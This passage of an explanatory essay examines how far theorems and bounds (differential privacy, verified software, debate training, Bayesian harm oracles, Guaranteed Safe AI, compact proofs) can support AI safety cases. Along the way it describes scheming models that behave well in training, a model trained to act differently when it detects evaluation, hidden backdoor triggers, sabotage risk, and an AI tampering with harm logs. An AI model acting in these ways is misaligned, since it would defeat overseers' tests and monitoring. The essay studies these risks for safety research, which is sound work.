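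The theory of differential privacy was sound, but the program added too little noise because it used too low a figure for how much one record could affect a batch of examples. Adding enough noise restores the guarantee but usually makes the model less accurate. An audit like this can prove that a claimed limit on leakage is false, but it can't prove that a program is private, because a better test might find more.

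Formally verified software has a better record, though its failures follow the same pattern. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. Programmers had proved each system correct with the help of a computer, but the study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

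None of the 16 bugs was in the proven protocols, though such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. Eleven were in the unproven code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, which define what "correct" means, and two were in the verification tools. The bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the proof. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing kit for those parts, which could detect 13 of the bugs automatically.

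A neural network has many more connections of this kind than a database does. Even if the clinics had a perfect proof about their model, another program would have to remove formatting from the messages, truncate long ones and put the answer in the right queue. If that program drops everything after the first 500 words, the line about chest pain may never reach the model.

### When the limit is too pessimistic

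The failures so far made systems look safer than they were, but a bound can also make a system look much more dangerous than it seems to be in practice.

Differential privacy is again the clearest case. Developers often train with limits such as $\varepsilon = 8$, because stronger privacy reduces accuracy too much. At that level, the guarantee allows one person's record to make an outcome up to $e^8$, or about 2,981, times as likely. Suppose an attacker wants to know whose records a model trained on and is willing to wrongly flag one in every 1,000 people whose records weren't used. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker could identify at most 0.27% of the people in the training data. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is above 100%, so it is vacuous for this attack.

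Known attacks usually do much worse than the privacy guarantee allows. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues hid a random number in the training text of a small language model and could recover it when the model was trained in the ordinary way. They then added noise during training, but so little that $\varepsilon$ was about a billion. A guarantee that weak excludes nothing, yet the model showed almost no sign of having memorised the number.

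These models may be safer than the proof shows. The theorem has to cover the worst possible dataset and an attacker who knows every record except the target and sees each step of training, whereas a real attacker usually sees only the finished model. Capping each record's influence may also be enough to prevent memorisation, even with little noise.

The other reading is that the attacks are weak. An attack shows only the minimum amount of information that leaks, and a better attack may find more. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) introduced an attack that was about ten times as effective as earlier ones when false alarms had to be rare. The models it studied had no privacy protection, but the result shows that a record of failed attacks can be misleading.

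Milad Nasr and colleagues tested both readings in *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) by giving attackers increasing power. Attackers who saw only the finished model found much less leakage than the theorem allows. Those who could also choose the training data and interfere with the updates came close to the limit. So the limit is roughly right for attackers with that much access, and part of the apparent safety comes from real attackers having less.

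If a developer keeps the intermediate versions of a model secret and strangers can't insert training data, the leakage is probably far below the proven limit. The developer then has to maintain both conditions, because publishing the intermediate versions would remove part of the protection. The true leakage should lie between the amount the best known attack detects and the proven limit. In Tramèr and colleagues' audit, the attack detected more leakage than the limit allowed, which is how they knew that something was broken. When an attack detects far less than the limit allows, neither figure is a good estimate of the true leakage.

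A pessimistic bound can lead to bad decisions. A developer who looked only at $\varepsilon$ might reject training with light noise as worthless, even though it would have stopped every attack tried so far. Another might see $\varepsilon = 8$ described as "provably private" and assume far more protection than the proof guarantees.

### What a premise check would have caught

Checking the system as built would have caught most of the failures caused by code and configuration. Interval arithmetic removes the rounding errors, the audit exposed the faulty privacy program, and the testing kit found most of the bugs around verified software. In Anthropic's four incidents, someone could have tried to open an outside website from the test machine before starting. These checks take little work compared with proving the original theorems, and they matter more than tightening the bound, because the chance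 that a premise is false is usually larger than the bound itself.

Test recognition is harder to detect. Developers can ask a model what it thinks a task is for, read its reasoning and compare simulated transcripts with real ones. These checks can disprove the same-source premise, as they did for the newer models in AISI's experiments, but finding no sign of test recognition doesn't prove the premise. A model would also pass if it hid its suspicions or recognised tests from a detail the developers didn't check.

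When a model has been trained on near-copies of a test, the useful check is to measure its behaviour in quite different situations, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their audit. The low scores on their three tests were accurate, but it would have been a mistake to apply them to situations the tests didn't cover.

Checking the certificate's premises would not have stopped the Shadow Attack, because they were all true. Checking premises wouldn't help with weak privacy limits either, because the theorem holds but its bound is far from the leakage that people can measure. Somebody found the Shadow Attack by asking what else an attacker could do to a picture. For the privacy limits, the only remedies are stronger attacks or better theorems.

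## How do safety cases use theoretical guarantees today?

Today's AI safety cases rely little on theorems. Anthropic's risk reports are based mainly on tests and experience, and arguments in which a theorem is central are still research proposals. Each proposal depends on a premise that nobody can yet establish, usually about how training behaves or how the world works. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but a proof can't show that its own premises are true.

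### What a developer's risk report relies on

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set out the kind of evidence and argument it expected to need for more capable models. The report dealt with sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its external *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, summarises Anthropic's conclusion as a risk that is very low but not negligible.

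Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, begins its argument with three claims:

- Anthropic had little reason to expect dangerous misalignment in the first place. It cites experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model even for research.
- An assessment before release found that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own. It did find limited misalignment that depended on the context.
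- The model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks.

The order of the claims makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. The first claim sets the odds before testing, and the second supplies the evidence. The third is necessary because a model that could fake good results would pass whether or not it was safe, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

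None of these grounds is a generalisation or trust-region bound. Such a bound would not support the first or third claim, and for the second, a held-out test gives a tighter limit. One company's report can't establish that no developer cites a bound, but the research literature also suggests that safety cases don't usually rely on them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) describes itself as the first sketch to use theory about training, instead of test results, as its central evidence.

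Outside review is now a regular part of the process. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, though more analysis would help in places. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has rules for choosing reviewers, giving them access and deciding what they cover.

### Two criticisms of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, from the field of safety assurance, think AI safety cases start too late. Most of these cases rest on tests that found nothing wrong with a finished model. Aircraft makers also test their engines, for example by checking what happens when a bird hits one, but the safety case for an engine rests mostly on decisions engineers made throughout its design to prevent harm. In the safety assurance tradition, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service.

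Engineers begin by listing hazards, which are potential sources of harm. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, remove the hazards they can and reduce the rest. Feakins and colleagues sketch how this might apply to a model that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. In their example, the danger starts with the training data, which is too large for developers to remove every relevant passage. The developers therefore train the model on human feedback to refuse requests for such help, and add further safety training because the first round works imperfectly. Someone with the authority to do so then accepts the remaining risk in writing.

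This criticism matters for mathematical bounds because hazard analysis determines which quantity is worth bounding. If the clinics began by asking how a message about chest pain could fail to reach a nurse in time, they might find the program that cuts off everything after 500 words, which they would never find by tightening the bound on the model's misfiling rate.

Feakins and colleagues also object to the way some AI safety cases use the notation. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument in between. A theorem's premises would normally appear in that argument, so leaving it out makes a false premise harder to spot.

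Feakins and colleagues partly accept the objection that frontier AI is too new for methods from older industries. They expect many quantitative methods to transfer badly, and they doubt that formal methods, which use proofs to check software, can work on large neural networks. Their own example is qualitative. It shows where to record the risk that refusal training fails but not how to estimate it, so a developer who followed their advice would still need good evidence about the model.

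Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has the more basic objection that safety cases are bad for their writers' judgement. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so, and Greenblatt would prefer researchers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks from the start of development. They see the complaint as a version of an old one about "paper safety", where the document only confirms what its writers had already decided. The Nimrod inquiry suggests that Greenblatt's worry is realistic even in an industry with decades of practice.

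Writing a safety case can also help researchers see what they don't know. Buhl and colleagues report that their sketch clarified their thinking and became the basis for part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. But they weren't seeking approval for a product, and a developer's staff would be under much more pressure to reach a favourable conclusion.

Greenblatt also doubts that companies could make a strong enough case for very capable models in the next few years. In one optimistic scenario, all the evidence looks favourable and the chance that a model is scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) is still 3%. Getting that down to 0.25% would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12. A generalisation bound can't provide that evidence, because a scheming model that behaves well in training gets the same bound as an honest one.

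### From a debate theorem to a deployment claim

The debate sketch addresses this problem by trying to show that training leaves a model no way to gain by being dishonest. The model does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work by faking results. One copy answers questions and can't run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

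During training, two copies of the model play a game. One, the prover, breaks its answer to a question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. A model that simulates human judges decides whether the smallest claims are true, and both players earn rewards based on the result. The aim is for honesty to be the best strategy for both players at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its own strategy.

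An older theorem shows that if debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can still reach the right answer to extremely hard questions. Real debaters have limited computing power, and one might win with an argument that contains a flaw neither can find. Buhl and colleagues therefore rely on a newer version of the debate game, unpublished when they wrote, which they think makes such arguments a losing strategy.

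The table follows their argument from the theorem to the claim about deployment.

| Step | Support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game almost perfectly | a proof | theorem |
| Training has stopped improving the debaters | smaller and smaller gains, answers that look reasonable | empirical |
| Training can find the near-perfect debaters in a realistic time | a theorem about a simpler kind of game | weak theory |
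| The debaters aren't avoiding strategies that would earn more | "exploration guarantees" | missing |
| Near-perfect debaters give almost the same answers as a complete debate | a proof | theorem |
| A complete debate usually reaches the truth | theoretical arguments, trial debates, tests of the simulated judge | partly empirical, partly missing |
| The error rate stays low during use | continued training, with checks on how it is set up | mostly empirical |
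| A few errors can't cause a disaster | expert analysis of threats and a calculation | judgement and arithmetic |

The "complete debate" would explore every argument and counterargument, which would take far too much computation to run. Only two of the eight steps in the sketch depend on proofs about the debate game itself, and the sketch describes what those proofs must show but doesn't include them.

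The biggest gap is the fourth step. A model could keep a dishonest habit by avoiding the strategies that training would reward in its place. Training would then converge and the results would look normal, but the theorem about near-perfect players would not apply. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as training the estimator further against a fixed prover and seeing whether the prover's reward falls, but they say nobody yet knows how to detect it reliably. They also call it "mostly a hunch" that this avoidance is the main way training could go wrong.

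The sixth step also has an empty box. The theorem allows the debaters' answers to differ slightly from those of a complete debate, so small changes in probability must not flip the final answer. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to show this. In their preferred version of the game, questions that fail this condition get no answer, so the gap affects usefulness more than safety. Mistakes by human judges are a greater danger. Random mistakes should average out over training, but if people are consistently wrong about some kind of claim, the model will learn to be wrong in the same way.

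The last step needs an assumption about how errors cluster. Suppose the model takes 10,000 actions per session, an average of 0.1% of them (ten per session) are bad, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions in the same session. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more in a session is below one in a billion billion. Without independence, it could be as high as 20%, because the model could behave perfectly in four of every five sessions and take 50 bad actions in the fifth. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. To be equally cautious about timing, a developer would have to limit the number of errors in each session, not just the average.

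They also give a version of the guarantee that covers total harm. Let $\rho$ be the most harm that one decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, $\varepsilon'$ the error rate after debate training, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Then the extra harm, compared with an honest system, is of order

$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

The first term grows slowly, but the second grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With an error rate of 0.1% and a million decisions, the second term equals 1,000 worst-case decisions. The phrase "of order" also means the result includes an unknown constant, so a developer couldn't compare it with a safety threshold.

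The argument works only where serious harm would take many bad actions. If a single action could be catastrophic, retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques" and suggest combining it with independent evidence from tests and the model's internals.

### A bound on the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action before an AI takes it. A separate system estimates an upper limit on the probability that the action causes harm, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

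The system considers many theories of how the world works. It gives each a prior weight, then shifts weight toward the theories that best predict the data. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the right member can see. Listening to the most pessimistic member would be safe, but if anyone can join, however implausible their views, someone will object to every action. The system therefore has to heed pessimistic theories only to the extent that the data make them plausible.

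When the data are independent draws from one source, the rule is to multiply each theory's current weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and adopt the theory with the highest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data, the probability of harm predicted by the adopted theory is never lower than the true probability. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a developer could never be sure of having enough.

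An AI that acts in the world influences what it sees next, so its data are not independent. For this case they prove a different bound. Let $w_i$ be the current weight of theory $i$, $h_i$ the probability of harm it predicts, and $p$ the prior weight of the true theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at every moment,

$$\text{true probability of harm} \le \frac{\max_i w_i h_i}{\delta\,p}.$$

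The proof works because real-world data rarely lower the true theory's weight, $w$, by much. The expected value of $1/w$ never rises, and since $1/w$ is positive, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. So if $w$ starts at $p$, it never falls below $\delta p$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The true theory's weight times its predicted harm can't exceed the largest such product among all the theories, so its predicted harm is then at most that largest product divided by $\delta p$.

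This bound is usually vacuous. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million and $\delta$ is 5%, the formula multiplies the largest product by 20 million. A theory with a weight of 1% that predicts a 1% chance of harm would then make the bound 200,000%.

A second version avoids this by ranking the theories by weight and keeping a shortlist. A theory makes the list if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always on the list, and the true chance of harm is no higher than the highest chance any listed theory predicts. This limit can't exceed 100%. But when $p$ is tiny, $\alpha$ has to be tiny too, so many far-fetched theories make the list, and a high prediction of harm from any one of them can block an action.

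All these results require the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. If its weight starts at zero, no evidence can raise it, because updating only multiplies weights. Nobody can check this premise without already knowing the truth, and the true theory of a hospital or an economy may be too complicated for any computer to include among its candidates. If the true theory is left out and the data are independent, the weights still settle on the theories closest to it in KL divergence. But a theory can be very close and still be wrong about rare harm. If a theory gives a one-in-a-million accident a probability of one in a billion and gets everything else right, its divergence is only about 0.000006 nats per observation.

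Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small game where the premise was true by design. In each round, the player picks one of ten actions and receives a reward, and the game ends in an explosion if the reward is too high. One of 1,024 possible rules determines the average rewards, and all the rules start with equal weight. The results over 10,000 games depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the system blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When it was close to 1, the system blocked very little and explosions were common.

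The bound held much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but only because it held for the safer actions. For large values of $\alpha$, the system usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. A developer who checked only how often the bound held overall would have missed these failures, which mattered most.

Harm also has to be recorded correctly. "Harm occurred" and "harm was logged" fit the data equally well until somebody, perhaps the AI, tampers with the log. Bengio and colleagues show that a cautious enough shortlist would include both interpretations until the first failure, so the system could treat tampering as a harm to avoid. They leave some problems open, including how to stop an AI from finding loopholes in the neural network that estimates these probabilities.

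### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Bengio and Cohen's bound is one possible part of a larger programme. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in very capable systems. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4%. They want AI systems to come with a guarantee built from three parts:

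- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI controls the cooling in a vaccine store. The specification is that the vaccines never get warmer than 8°C, and the world model describes how quickly the building warms up. The verifier then proves that no setting the AI can choose will break the limit. If the world model leaves out the door and someone props it open, the vaccines spoil even though the proof is correct.

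Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with a standard set of tests at level 2 and automated attempts to break the system at level 4. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough, and level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. They also rank world models from 0 to 5, with a black-box simulator learned from data at level 1 and a model that human experts have fully audited at level 3.

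They accept that world models will sometimes be wrong, and say how to allow for it. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe for $n$ steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, a plan of 1,000 steps has only a 37% guarantee of avoiding errors. Raising that to 99.9% would require an error rate of about one in a million per step, and someone would have to justify that rate with empirical evidence.

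Andrew Dickson's main argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that the guarantees would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson adds that a useful world model would need detailed data about starting conditions, which is often impossible to collect. A co-author of the original proposal quotes the critique at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

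Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than current verifiers can usefully handle. Moving the proof to a world model doesn't help, because somebody then has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong, and estimates that a machine that proves the DNA it makes is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

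The co-author replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. It needs to be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps much that couldn't. For example, the model of the vaccine store could assume that the door might be open at any time. The AI would then waste electricity by cooling too much, but the guarantee would hold even if a careless employee left the door open. This bound is loose by design, and it is useful as long as the proven temperature limit is still below 8°C.

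A second defence is a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. This works well when errors show up before they cause harm, as in a building that warms slowly, but it can't help when the harm is the first sign of an error.

One proposal for DNA is to prove something narrower. Researchers would show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without having to simulate a whole body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable. But the guarantee would cover only infection, and some proteins are poisonous without entering a cell. Engineers would have to find that gap through hazard analysis, because the proof wouldn't reveal it.

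The two sides end up closer than their titles suggest. The co-author doesn't expect the approach to work for chatbots, and recommends it for areas with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software. They still disagree about whether many narrow guarantees would do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The clinics' model reads free text from patients, so it is a poor candidate on either view.

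They also disagree about whether AI can make the modelling easier. Dickson thinks there is much less evidence that AI can help with modelling than with proofs. The co-author imagines AI assistants that suggest changes and find counterexamples while humans audit the result. Progress since then has been modest. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents verifiable learned models as a vision, although it cites early work that measures how far such a model departs from its environment. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviewed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, since mistakes can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way it evaluates plans.

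### What cheap proofs change

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, proving even simple facts about software took a lot of expert labour. They hoped that AI would eventually do most of it, and AI has since become good enough to help prove famous conjectures. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

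Nobody needs to read all 17 million lines. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, people only have to trust the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. The same approach could make it practical to verify much of the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that controls its permissions or puts the clinics' messages in the right queue. AI might also supply the two missing proofs in the debate sketch.

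Making proofs easier to produce and check helps less with the rest of the argument. Suppose an assessor has 5% doubt about a guarantee, made up of a 1% chance of a mistake in the proof and a 4% chance of a false premise. Checking the proof by computer removes the 1%, but the other 4% still limits what the assessor can claim, however small the bound is.

Stating the theorem is also harder for safety than for mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a few lines, and mathematicians agree on what it means, but there is no agreed way to write "no patient comes to harm" as a formula. An AI given the wrong formula will prove the wrong thing. A better prover also doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds's first objection, because some true facts about a network with billions of parameters may have no proof short enough to write down.

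A false premise can also go unnoticed for decades, even when every proof that uses it has been checked and found valid. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Many theorems showed that if the hypothesis is true, some other problem has no fast algorithm. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler versions within days, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The older theorems are still correct, but they no longer give any reason to think that the other problems are hard.

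A safety guarantee that depends on a world model could lose its support in the same way. Mathematicians learned from another proof that their hypothesis was false, and no one was hurt. If the world model for a vaccine store were false, the operators would find out from a temperature sensor, if they had installed one, or from a patient who fell ill.

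## What can a loose theorem contribute besides its number?

Even when a theorem's bound is useless, developers can use the theorem to decide what to monitor, to get ideas for a design, or to find out that their evidence could never support a claim. The last use is the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on an upper bound being close to the truth. Researchers are also trying to tighten the bounds by studying how a particular model works, but so far they have succeeded only with very small or random networks.

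### Monitoring the premises

The clinics' limit of 0.01% assumes that new messages come from the same source as the test messages. Suppose 5% of the summer test messages mentioned a cough. If nothing has changed, the chance that 25 or more of the next 200 messages mention one is less than one in 30,000. If staff count 25, they can conclude that this assumption is false and the limit no longer applies. The check takes little work because doctors don't have to decide the right queue for each message.

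In a safety case, this would be a monitored condition. The claim about misfiling would hold only while the count stayed below 25, and the case would state in advance what would happen if it did not. For example, a nurse might read every routine message within an hour instead of a day until staff had tested the model on new messages.

A normal count is much weaker evidence. Patients could start describing chest pain in unfamiliar words while the share of coughs stayed at 5%.

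Monitoring works the same way when the bound is vacuous, but then the clinics lose nothing when the bound stops applying, so they would need another reason to care about the premise. The proof may suggest one. In trust-region theory, the surrogate becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one, so a large divergence is a plausible warning sign. The acceptance rate in Trust Region Masking can serve as a warning for this reason, even though the bound behind it is vacuous. A vacuous bound gives no threshold for the warning, so developers still have to find out by experiment how often it comes before a real failure and how often it is a false alarm.

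### Design advice from an upper bound

A bound's formula shows what the bound depends on, such as the length of a task, the divergence between two policies or the size of a compressed model. Reducing one of these can lower the bound without reducing the true error, which may already be well below it.

Suppose the clinics' supplier trains the model on 10,000 messages and can store the update in either 1,000 or 2,000 bits. The compression bound at 95% confidence gives these results:

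| | 1,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Error on training messages | 4% | 1% |
| Penalty | 18.7 points | 26.4 points |
| Upper bound on true error | 22.7% | 27.4% |
| True error | 5% | 2% |

Both bounds are valid. The larger update has a higher bound but a lower true error, so a supplier who chose the update with the lower bound would deliver a model that misfiles 2.5 times as many messages.

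If the theorem gives an exact formula, the dependence must hold for the true error. For the warehouse robot, the share of dropped crates is the square of the share of fast driving. The TRPO penalty, by contrast, grows with the length of the task even for the clinics' model, where the surrogate has no error. A matching lower bound would show only that some task is as bad as the theorem allows.

In other cases, developers have to test the advice. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict the behaviour of neural networks from their internals. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* presents their method for estimating a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates statistics of the network's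 activity one layer at a time. It begins with averages and covariances and can also use more complicated statistics, up to some order $K$.

Their analysis predicted that for wide networks with random weights, the squared error would shrink in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of units per layer. With $K = 3$, doubling the width should cut the error by a factor of eight. It also predicted that the error would stop shrinking if they left out two corrections. Both predictions held for wide networks when they compared their estimates with averages over about 17 billion random inputs. In narrow networks, raising $K$ sometimes made the estimates worse.

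A safety case could cite a theorem to explain why developers built the system as they did. The evidence that the design works would come from an experiment like this one.

### Claims that the evidence can't support

An impossibility result shows that no method can reach a certain conclusion from a certain kind of evidence. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves one for testers who see only a model's outputs.

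Imagine two models that behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, where one is safe and the other harmful. Triggers make up a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of inputs in use. $L$ is the difference in average harm between the two models on triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester runs one of the models on $m$ random test inputs and estimates how much harm it will do in use. For at least one of the models, the average error of that estimate is at least

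$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the test contains no triggers. The two models then produce the same results, so the tester must give both the same estimate, although their true harm differs by $\delta L$. This argument gives a limit twice as high as the formula, so the lower bound is itself loose.

Suppose one in 300,000 summer messages describes a reaction to the flu vaccine, but one in ten does during the autumn vaccination campaign. Of two models, one sorts all of these messages correctly and the other misfiles them all. With 30,000 summer tests, the formula gives an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points for any estimate of the misfiling rate during the campaign. The clinics want to show that this rate is at most 0.01%. No statistical method can show that from the summer tests, and a tighter generalisation bound wouldn't help.

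In a safety case this is an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the step from the evidence to the claim. It shows that the clinics need different evidence, or far more of it, without suggesting that they have the bad model. They would need about 900,000 summer messages for a 95% chance of seeing even one vaccine reaction, so it would be much easier to write messages about vaccine reactions and test the model on those.

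The theorem does not rule out this solution. Srivastava's lower bound for testers who choose their own inputs is much weaker, at less than one in a million for these figures. But if certain functions are as hard to reverse as cryptographers assume, no practical amount of querying would reveal a trigger that somebody has hidden using cryptography.

Srivastava also calculates how many samples would be enough if developers had a probe, a tool that looks inside the model to detect whether an input has activated the trigger. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both on inputs that activate the trigger and on inputs that don't, about 1.5 million samples would bring the error within one percentage point at 95% confidence. This figure is an upper bound, and the method might need far fewer samples, so it isn't a good reason to reject probes.

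Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related result for models that can detect an evaluation. Passing a finite set of tests doesn't identify a model's underlying aims if different aims would have led to the same behaviour in those tests. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. A safety case therefore can't conclude that a model has good aims because it passed, but it can still claim that the model didn't misbehave under the tested conditions.

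Impossibility results have premises too, and their names can make them sound broader than they are. Panigrahy and Sharan prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no AI system can have all three properties in the title. They call a system "accurate" if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. They call it "trusted" if people assume it is accurate, and "human-level" if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

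For the proof, suppose the system's job is to say whether programs always finish running. Somebody writes a program G, which takes another program and a record of the system's analysis of it:

- If the record concludes that the other program always finishes, G runs that program on the same input and returns a different answer from the one it gets.
- Otherwise, G stops immediately.

If the system is accurate, G always finishes, because it only runs programs that finish. But if the system concluded that G finishes, somebody could give G its own code and the record of that analysis, and G would have to return an answer different from its own. This is impossible, so an accurate system can never conclude that G finishes, even though anyone who trusts the system can prove that it does in a few lines.

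A safety case that claimed all three properties in this strict sense would have to drop one. The clinics' claim, which allows one mistake in 10,000 messages, is unaffected.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

A proof about a particular model can use facts about how that model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

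There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models do the task. A model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and the model then copies the number it attends to most.

With this knowledge, a proof can cover many inputs at once. For the input 7, 20, 50, 31, the proof checks simpler inputs made from 50, 31, and copies of either 7 or 20. If the model gets all of these simpler inputs right, it must also get the original input right. Shorter proofs combine more cases and assume the worst about whatever they leave out.

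| Method of proof | Proven accuracy | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Combine more cases | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, handling sums less carefully | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Also simplify one part of the network | 63.3% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the resulting error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

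All six rows describe the same models, so a low bound can result from a poor proof rather than a poor model. Better understanding of the models can also tighten a proof without making it longer. Among the 151 models Gross and colleagues compared, those that fitted the simplified description more closely tended to get higher bounds from proofs of the same type. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network for accuracy and simplicity.

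A proof that a model's accuracy is at least 95.3% could be direct evidence in a safety case, although a held-out test could reach a similar figure with far less work. If a model gets 59 out of 59 random inputs right, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy is at least 95%. But the proof doesn't depend on which inputs are sampled, and because it uses the model's weights, it isn't subject to the limits on testers who see only outputs.

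The method works poorly when small errors have no pattern. A proof that simplifies several parts of a network separately has to assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way. In one case, this put the error limit orders of magnitude above the real error and made the accuracy bound trivial. Gross and colleagues expect the same problem in larger networks.

Later work has made some progress. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length in a 2025 study of networks trained on an abstract form of arithmetic. The 2026 paper outlines how to construct proofs automatically, using a second network that breaks a model's activity into features. Its bound is vacuous for a whole 33-million-parameter language model because the features interact too much.

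The error term in that vacuous bound was still useful. It measures how strongly the features interact, so the researchers penalised a closely related quantity when they trained the second network. Keeping only the strongest feature at each unit then preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. Early results suggest that the same measure could help detect sleeper agents, models with hidden triggers.

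Two other papers pursue related guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automatically discovered circuits, which are the parts of a network that carry out a task. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend findings about a single input to nearby inputs.

### Estimates without proof

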